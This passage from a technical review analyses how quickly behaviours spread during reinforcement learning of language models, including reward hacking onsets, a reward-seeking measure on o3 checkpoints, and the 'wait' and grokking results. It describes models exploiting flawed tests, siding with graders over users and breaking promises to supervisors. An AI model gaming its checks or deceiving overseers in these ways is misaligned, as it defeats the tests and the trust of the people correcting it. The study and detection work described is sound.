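A drop in the true reward was another early sign. The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100, about 60 steps before the official onset, and then collapsed to 12%. The drop came before the onset partly because the definition of a hack was strict. Programs that passed the flawed tests and scored between 0.1 and 0.8 on the complete ones counted as "narrow-honest" rather than as hacks, and they became more common before outright hacking took over. But the true reward isn't always such a clear signal. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a testbed for reward hacking, cheating began as the true reward fell in two models and as it leveled off in two others.

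### How wide the climb was within each run

The 164-step onset comes from a curve averaged over runs. The average hacking rate was 25% at step 164, about 40% at step 180 and close to 65% at the end, which suggests a transition width of roughly 50 to 60 steps. Instant jumps in every run could produce the same average if their onsets varied modestly, with a standard deviation of about 21 steps, so the average can't show that hacking spread gradually in any single run.

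The checkpoints with less than 5% hacking suggest that single runs rose more steeply than the average curve. Those with a high joint score went to an average of 37% hacking in 20 steps, while the average curve seems to need closer to 40 steps for the same rise. At the faster pace, a logistic curve would take about 25 steps to go from 10% to 90% of the ceiling. Single runs could have been steeper still, because 37% is also an average. Just over half of these checkpoints could have led to the 65% ceiling and the rest to almost no hacking. Separate curves for each run would show how steep the rises were.

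Beigi and colleagues then tested how quickly hacking could disappear and return. They copied the model at step 180, when it hacked about 40% of the time, and trained the copy with the complete tests as its reward. Hacking fell to 6% within 20 steps and eventually to 3%, but the joint score stayed at around 0.73. After 80 steps with the complete tests, they switched back to the flawed ones. Hacking reached 25% again in 22 steps, which they describe as 7.5 times as fast as the first time, when it took 164 steps.

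Most of that difference seems to come from the starting point. The original 164 steps include the whole flat stretch, while the second climb began at 3%. The second climb reached 25% in 22 steps, so the log-odds rose by 0.11 per step, slightly less than the rate of at least 0.12 for the quiet checkpoints with high scores. That is fast, but probably not much faster than the original climb from the same level. A fairer comparison would count the steps each original run took from 3% to 25%.

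The two-output model also helps explain why honest reward didn't eliminate hacking. As hacks become rarer, fewer groups of rollouts contain one for the update to discourage. Hacking therefore fell quickly from 40% to 6%, then took up to 60 more steps to reach 3%. Wu and Tang saw hacking return without any change to the reward, so a low hacking rate late in a run isn't good evidence that the model has lost the ability to hack.

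The warning time was shorter when the model had already learned to hack. In another test from step 180, Beigi and colleagues fixed two of the three flaws and left one. Within 60 steps, the model exploited the remaining flaw in 49% to 61% of outputs, depending on the flaw. Its ability to explain the flaw rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of the flaw did. A team that ran the probes every 20 steps could easily miss this lead.

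Measurements of the model's internal activations gave slightly earlier warnings, at about steps 22, 43 and 96. These warnings were retrospective, though, because Beigi and colleagues identified the relevant activation patterns in the checkpoint from step 200 and then looked for them in earlier ones. Removing the patterns lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while ordinary coding accuracy fell only from 61% to 59%. This suggests that the patterns contribute to hacking rather than merely rising at the same time.

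A team can ask the direct questions before a run finishes, but it needs examples of the exploit to ask about. If it knows its environment's flaws, it could use the questions to forecast an onset, though an unknown flaw could still surprise it. Asking the questions is probably worth the effort even when the model writes out its reasoning, because about a third of the exploit reasoning they revealed did not appear in what the model wrote while solving problems.

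### Runs where hacking hardly spread

A collection of sudden onsets can mislead if it leaves out the runs that never had one. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, describes attempts to produce hacking in Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, using about 750 coding problems, 26 kinds of exploit, and several training methods and settings. The models learned to hack very slowly or not at all, unless the prompts told them to look for exploits.

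In the run that EleutherAI plots, the gap between the flawed reward and a secure one grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Some of that gap came from honest programs with bugs, which passed when the flawed tests were too easy, rather than from the intended exploits. The gap therefore overstates how much the model had learned to cheat.

*Steering RL Training* found hacking within 100 steps in a smaller model from the same family, so the choice of Qwen can't be the whole explanation. The variety of exploits may be part of it. The test-overwriting trick works on every problem, but each of EleutherAI's exploits works only on problems with a matching flaw. Suppose the 26 kinds are equally common, each starts at 0.09% on the problems where it works, and learning one doesn't help with the others. Then only 1 in 26 rollouts can reinforce a given exploit, and under the squared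 law a 90-step wait becomes about 2,300 steps.

A separate experiment supports the assumption that Qwen models transfer little from one exploit to another. EleutherAI fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploits and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of them. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used an exploit in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Reinforcement learning might therefore spread hacking more quickly in GPT-OSS, although this experiment didn't test that.

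A slow start doesn't rule out a fast climb later, since the squared curve is also nearly flat for most of the time before it rises. EleutherAI's results are good evidence that hacking can take longer to emerge than a feasible run lasts, but they don't show what the eventual climb would look like.

*Which Loopholes Get Found?* also suggests that an exploit can need a lot of practice. Its runs use an AI judge as the only reward and last 300 steps, with 256 rollouts per step. The main runs cover 462 patterns of wrong answers that a judge might accept, but the analysis of onset times has only 14 onsets. As a check, one judge accepted any answer that wasn't in the required box. The model didn't begin to exploit even this obvious flaw until step 150, after about 300 accepted samples, which were less than 1% of the roughly 38,000 rollouts by then.

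IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes another way to measure how fast an onset is. The researchers built four training environments with loopholes and counted the steps between a new exploit's first appearance and the point when it became the model's usual strategy. The account doesn't give the counts, but it describes two routes to hacking. When models graded their own answers, they found the exploit by chance and training then amplified it. When the reward was word overlap between a summary and a reference text, training favored the shortcut from the start.

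Even with the numbers, counting steps from the first hack wouldn't show how abrupt the climb was. If the first hack came after about four steps, as in the coding run, the count would be about 86 steps for both reference curves. That count includes nearly all of the flat stretch, and it would grow if the team sampled more rollouts and found the first hack earlier. Counting the steps from 10% to 90% of the final rate would avoid both problems.

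### Four versions of o3

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's frontier model o3 without safety training. They measured reward-seeking, which they define as how strongly a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is a measure of a possible cause of reward hacking rather than a count of hacks.

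To measure it, they fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy might learn that the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while another learned the reverse. If the copies' rates of using single quotation marks are p₁ and p₂, the score is

ln(p₁/(1 − p₁)) − ln(p₂/(1 − p₂))

A positive score means that the model sides with the grader over the users. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's scores rose from the early checkpoint to the late one, whether it was compared with users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. Scores for pairs without the grader changed comparatively little.

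In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could then complete its task only by breaking the promise. The early checkpoint broke its promise 40% of the time after learning that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 24% after learning that the grader rewards honesty. For the late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The difference between the two rates, in log-odds, grew from 0.7 to 4.2.

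The honesty result can't show a jump because it uses only the first and last of the four checkpoints. The coding result uses all four, with three gaps between them. If nearly all of the increase had fallen in one gap, the result would have shown which gap contained the change, but not how much of that gap the change took up.

Højmark and colleagues describe an upward trend and don't claim a jump. The trend was nearly monotonic (almost always rising) on two of the evaluations, with smaller and less certain increases on two others. That fits a gradual change, but averaging over 14 evaluations could hide abrupt changes that happened at different times. The results support a real increase in reward-seeking but don't establish how quickly it happened.

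More checkpoints would help, but the full method needs 36 fine-tuned models per checkpoint, which comes to 144 for the four checkpoints and would be 720 for twenty. Researchers looking only for a jump could follow one coding habit and one pair of authorities, which takes two fine-tuned models per checkpoint, or 40 for twenty. They could then add checkpoints wherever the score changed most. Golechha and colleagues tested one small open model for misalignment at every checkpoint, so the main obstacles for a frontier model are probably cost and access to the saved weights.

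## Reflective wording and new skills under close measurement

Researchers have also reported sudden onsets of harmless behaviors during reinforcement learning, and they have measured two of these more closely than most misbehavior. One is a reasoning model's habit of writing "wait" and then rethinking its answer. The other is success on programming puzzles that the starting model almost never solves. In both cases, much of the debate has been about whether reinforcement learning created something new, and there is less evidence on how fast the change happened.

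### The word "wait" in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to a base model, which had only learned to predict text. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the run, which lasted 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts each and rewarded only correct answers and a required format. In one solution, an intermediate version of the model broke off to write, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Guo and colleagues use "aha moment" for a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait" during training.

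The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The combined count of ten reflective words, including "wait," "mistake," "verify" and "check," rose gradually to five to seven times its starting level. The claim of suddenness therefore applies only to "wait." A combined count can hide a jump in a single word, just as an average over prompts can hide a jump on a single prompt.

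These dates are too coarse to give a transition width. The run took about 198 hours, so 1,000 steps took about 19 hours at the average pace. If "wait" took 1,000 steps to become common, the increase was brief compared with the run, but the team had most of a day to notice it. Even with a complete log, the team couldn't date the change to a single step, because the training program generated 8,192 outputs at a time and used them for 16 updates.

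Guo and colleagues also changed the run around the time of the spikes. At step 8,200 they doubled the maximum output length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and they attribute a jump in length and performance at that step to the new limit. A higher limit can raise a word count immediately, without changing the weights, because outputs that the program used to cut off can now continue. If the model wrote "wait" mostly late in long attempts, the count could have jumped in the first batch after the change. Spikes between steps 8,000 and 8,200 would need another explanation, but the reported timing doesn't show whether there were any.

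Length could also explain the gradual rise in the other words. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek's word counts aren't adjusted for length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model with the finished R1-Zero on 500 competition math problems. The average correct answer grew from 621 to 4,965 characters, and incorrect answers also became about eight times as long, which is more than enough to produce a five- to sevenfold increase in a word count. The ten words together may not have become more common per thousand words. This comparison is rough because the two teams may have used different problems. Length also doesn't explain the rise of "wait" very well, since a word that is nearly absent would probably still be uncommon in answers eight times as long.

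Liu and colleagues think some of the extra length comes from GRPO itself. The standard formula divides each rollout's contribution by its length, so a long wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one. Training then favors longer wrong answers, which contain more of every word.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues also found reflection in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model that DeepSeek trained into R1-Zero, before any reinforcement learning. In one answer the base model wrote, "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." Nearly all the other base models they tested reflected on their answers too. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) cites such evidence to argue that reflection alone can't define an aha moment.

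The study is better evidence that reflection occurred than of how often it occurred. Liu and colleagues counted a problem if at least one of eight answers to it showed reflection. If 2% of answers show reflection, about 15% of problems are counted, and if 10% do, 57% are. They also left "wait" off their keyword list because it caused too many false positives, so their results don't give a starting rate for the word whose use later spiked.

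In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on fewer than 5,000 logic puzzles about characters who always lie or always tell the truth. Words like "check" and "verify" became steadily more frequent over the first 1,800 steps, with no sudden jumps. The model was already reflecting on its answers by step 10. Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning probably has no sudden aha moment.

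Their two findings don't support that conclusion equally. Reflection at step 10 is evidence that the behavior needed little training to appear, but it is weak evidence of how fast the behavior spread afterwards. The smooth curves are evidence about speed, but only for this run, which started from a model that could already follow instructions. They also agree with part of DeepSeek's report, in which Guo and colleagues saw a gradual rise in the use of their ten words taken together.

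Keyword counts can also be fragile. Xie and colleagues found that answers containing "re-evaluate" scored much higher, while answers containing "reevaluate" scored lower. The model almost never wrote "reevaluate", so a few unusual answers could have produced the difference.

### Eighteen runs from models that lacked the word

Kou and colleagues tested more directly whether reinforcement learning can introduce the word "wait". They collected 18 runs that started from nine base models, of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, in which the word was rare or absent. Accuracy on math problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but in 17 of the runs "wait" still occurred fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens at the end.

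In one of these runs, accuracy rose from 10.8% to 91.4%, but the final model used "wait" only 4 times in about 2.4 million tokens, or 1.7 times per million. The base model didn't use it at all in 424,454 tokens, but by the 3/n rule for the detection floor, the base model's true rate could have been as high as 7 per million. Use of the word may have risen, fallen or stayed the same, but it wasn't necessary for the improvement.

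At the cutoff of 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens, an answer of 2,000 tokens would contain 0.1 uses on average, so the word could appear in up to one answer in ten and still count as absent. Reward hacking in 10% of answers would be a serious problem. Most of the 17 runs ended far below the cutoff, though, so a stricter one would change the result only slightly.

The rule also compares only the start and end of each run. In one run from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the rate rose from 0.02 to 0.08 at steps 100 and 200, then fell to 0.03 by step 400. It counts among the 17 even though the word's rate was above the cutoff in the middle of the run. Nobody outside the developer can check for a temporary rise like this in a released model that has no public intermediate checkpoints.

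The exception among the 18 runs started from the same Qwen3 base model but used a different training recipe. The base model used "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model used it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, more than 100 times as often. A larger model trained with the same recipe stayed just below the cutoff. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller model had picked up the word from its pretraining data.

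These results, along with Liu and colleagues' examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base, are strong evidence that reinforcement learning did not introduce the word in R1-Zero. They don't show how fast its use spread during that run. Kou and colleagues looked for training runs with public intermediate checkpoints, and R1-Zero's was not among those they tested. DeepSeek published the finished model's weights but, as Xie and colleagues note, not its training code or data. It therefore seems that nobody outside the company can measure or reproduce the increase.

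If DeepSeek kept the rollouts, it could probably settle the question by counting "wait" per 1,000 tokens in each batch of 8,192 outputs between about steps 7,000 and 9,000, using only the first 32,768 tokens of each output. The cutoff would remove the immediate effect of the higher token limit, and the counts would show whether the word was already spreading before step 8,200.

### How fast "wait" spread in OLMo-3

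The developers of OLMo-3, a language model, released checkpoints from both pretraining and reinforcement learning, so Kou and colleagues could track its use of "wait" from the beginning. During most of pretraining, the 7-billion-parameter version used the word at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens. After mid-training, a later stage whose data included worked examples of reasoning, the rate was 4.03. This hundredfold rise, by far the largest in the model's training, came before any reinforcement learning. It isn't clear how abrupt the rise was, because the first checkpoint they tested from mid-training came after about 47,700 steps.

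Reinforcement learning then made a common word more common.

| Checkpoint | Start | Step 200 | Step 400 | Step 700 | Step 1,900 | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | 4.9 | 6.1 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 17.0 | 12.4 |

If the transition is measured from 10% to 90% of the rise between the starting rate and the peak, it began at about step 200, when the rate was 6.1, and ended when the rate reached 15.8, somewhere between steps 700 and 1,900. The transition therefore took at least 500 steps and possibly up to 1,700. It might still have included a short steep section, because the only tests between steps 700 and 1,900 were at steps 1,000 and 1,400.

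The wording also changed, with the share of uses written as "wait" followed by a comma falling from 89% to 38%. Kou and colleagues describe this as a change of level between steps 1,000 and 1,900 rather than a gradual trend. There was only one test between those steps, so most of the fall could have taken a single update or several hundred.

The size of the rise depends heavily on the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly sampling favors the most likely tokens. At a temperature of 1.0, the rate rose about 2.5-fold from start to end. At 0.6, it rose 15-fold, from 5.1 to 76.5 per 1,000 tokens. Some of that increase probably came from answers that got stuck repeating themselves, since 29% of the final model's answers hit the length limit. A team that changed the temperature between two tests could easily mistake the effect of that change for a sudden onset.

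A rate per token also differs from the share of outputs that show a behavior. At 4.9 uses of "wait" per 1,000 tokens, a 2,000-token answer already contains about ten, so the share of answers with at least one "wait" was probably high before training and had little room to grow.

Kou and colleagues came closer to measuring a behavior by planting arithmetic errors in partly finished solutions. The model wrote "wait" within two sentences of an error 47% of the time before reinforcement learning and 74% of the time after it. False alarms, where the model wrote "wait" after a correct step, rose only from 20% to 25%, so the increase was mostly in response to errors.

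Using another AI model to label reflection is riskier. On 60 sentences from the base model and a late checkpoint, one AI judge put the share that revised earlier work at 26% for the base model and 13% for the checkpoint. Human experts put it at 1% and 16%. The judge overcounted revisions in the base model so much that a rise looked like a fall.

The base rate helps show where a behavior came from, but whether the behavior grows depends on the training, even when the base rate is high. When Kou and colleagues trained the same OLMo-3 base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, without a KL penalty, "wait" fell to 81% of its starting rate. In the released run, it had risen by 58% at the same step. They also taught a small model to write "wait" about 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens and then applied reinforcement learning. After 400 steps, accuracy had risen from 41% to 78%, and the word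 didn't appear in about 3 million tokens.

### A puzzle skill that starts near zero

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) study a skill that was much rarer at the start. Their benchmark, DELTA, contains families of related problems in five areas: competitive programming, database queries, formal proofs, simulations of bouncing balls, and a puzzle called Manufactoria. They based the puzzle on a 2010 computer game but invented a new programming language for it so models couldn't have memorized the solutions.

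In HAS, the most closely examined puzzle family, the model writes a program that checks whether a colored tape contains a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red. In one example, the untrained model's program stops at the first wrong color, when it should return to the right earlier state and continue checking. The same idea works for every puzzle in the family, so learning it could improve performance on hundreds of prompts at about the same time.

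The 4-billion-parameter starting model solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each. Sun and colleagues trained it on 742 other puzzles, with 768 rollouts per step. Training with GRPO made no progress when only programs that passed every test earned a reward, because every rollout failed. They next gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. This score improved for about 100 steps and then leveled off, and almost no programs were fully correct.

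Training worked when it started with partial credit and then switched to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then climbed abruptly, and the finished model solved all of the test puzzles.

Sun and colleagues call this grokking, but unlike a network in ordinary grokking, the model was also failing on its training puzzles. The plateau is closer to the one the two-output model predicts for a rare rewarded behavior.

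The same pattern appeared with a 14-billion-parameter model and on other problems. On bouncing-ball simulations, the 4-billion-parameter model could already solve a few of the easy problems, so it needed no warm-up. Its success rate stayed near zero for a long time and then jumped to about 70% around step 200. This rate is an average over six types of simulation, so the steep rise suggests the model improved on several at once.

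### Hidden progress during the plateau

A rate described as "fewer than 1%" could still have grown a lot. Sun and colleagues report the rate of fully correct programs after partial-credit training as below 0.01% in one place and below 1% in another. An increase from 0.01% to 1% would be almost invisible on a linear scale, but it would raise the log-odds by 4.6, as much as an increase from 1% to 50%.

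The table shows what other measurements would find at different success rates, assuming that every puzzle is equally hard.

| Success rate per attempt | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average successes in a 768-rollout step | 0.08 | 0.8 | 8 | 77 |
| Chance of solving a puzzle in 128 attempts | 1.3% | 12% | 72% | nearly 100% |

The chance of at least one success in 128 attempts could therefore have risen from about 1% to 72% while the ordinary success rate looked flat. Sun and colleagues report this measure for the model before and after training but not for checkpoints during the plateau. They also don't report how partial credit changed after they switched rewards. So the published results can't show how much the model improved during the plateau.

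Some programs must have passed every test before the jump, though. After the switch, a group of rollouts could change the weights only if at least one of its programs passed every test, and the run had no KL penalty that could have changed them otherwise.

In another experiment that supports this, Sun and colleagues saved successful programs and put up to three of them into later groups for the same puzzle. The climb came earlier, which could happen only if the model was already producing successes to save. The earlier climb also suggests that the plateau lasted so long partly because successes were scarce.

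The climb was slower with the saved programs than without them. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because the programs came from older versions of the model. Another possible reason, based on the growth laws, is that a model with old successes to replay depends less on sampling new ones, so its growth should look more logistic, starting earlier and climbing more gently.

If the success rate in the original run rose from 0.01% to 1% over the 450 steps, it would take about another 450 steps to reach 50% under the logistic law, but only about 5 under the squared law. An abrupt climb therefore fits the squared law much better. But Sun and colleagues don't report how many steps the climb took, so it could have lasted 5 steps or several dozen. Their runs took about three days per 1,000 steps, so a 5-step climb would last about 20 minutes and a 50-step climb about three and a half hours.

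It's also possible that very little changed until the model happened to find the right strategy, which is closer to how Sun and colleagues describe the jump. The training log could help distinguish the two explanations. Successes would become more and more frequent throughout the plateau if the skill was growing steadily but undetected, whereas they would stay about equally rare and then increase quickly after one or a few lucky programs if the model discovered the strategy late. Pooling ten steps gives 7,680 rollouts and a detection floor of about 0.04%, which is low enough to follow the last part of the plateau but not its beginning.

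Partial credit alone is probably not a good sign of a coming breakthrough. In a harder family of puzzles, where a program has to add colors to the front of the tape, partial credit also rose modestly and leveled off, but the model never produced a fully correct program during that training. Someone who watched only partial credit could have expected a breakthrough in both families. Rare full successes would have been more informative, because the all-or-nothing reward can reinforce only those.

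The abruptness depended on the training as well as the skill. In a family where the starting model occasionally succeeded, training with the all-or-nothing reward from the start brought slow progress with occasional setbacks. A 100-step warm-up made the improvement faster and steadier. The published settings list only one random seed, so it isn't clear how much the timing or width of these climbs would vary between repeated runs.

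### A nonzero start and a fast climb

A nonzero base rate is good evidence against a behavior having appeared from nothing, but not against a rapid increase in its frequency. The coding model in *Steering RL Training* also had a nonzero base rate, yet it was hacking regularly within 100 steps. A few examples of "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base are therefore compatible with either a slow or a sudden spread.

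A behavior's starting rate affects how steeply it climbs. Under the squared law, a behavior that starts at 0.01% and reaches 50% after 450 steps takes only about one step to climb from 10% to 90%. If it starts at 1%, the same climb takes about 110 steps. Without a measured starting rate for "wait" in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the evidence is incomplete on both how fast its use rose and where it came from. If the puzzles were all equally hard, the 12,800 failed attempts put the starting rate for solving them below about 0.02%, so a very steep climb is plausible.

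The puzzle result is currently the better evidence for a sudden onset. The prompts and the reward stayed the same after the warm-up, and whether a program is fully correct is a clear measure that longer answers can't inflate. In R1-Zero, the count of "wait" could grow with the length of the answers, and the length limit doubled close to the reported jump. A rise in "wait" per 1,000 tokens before step 8,200 would make DeepSeek's case much stronger, even if the base model had already used the word.
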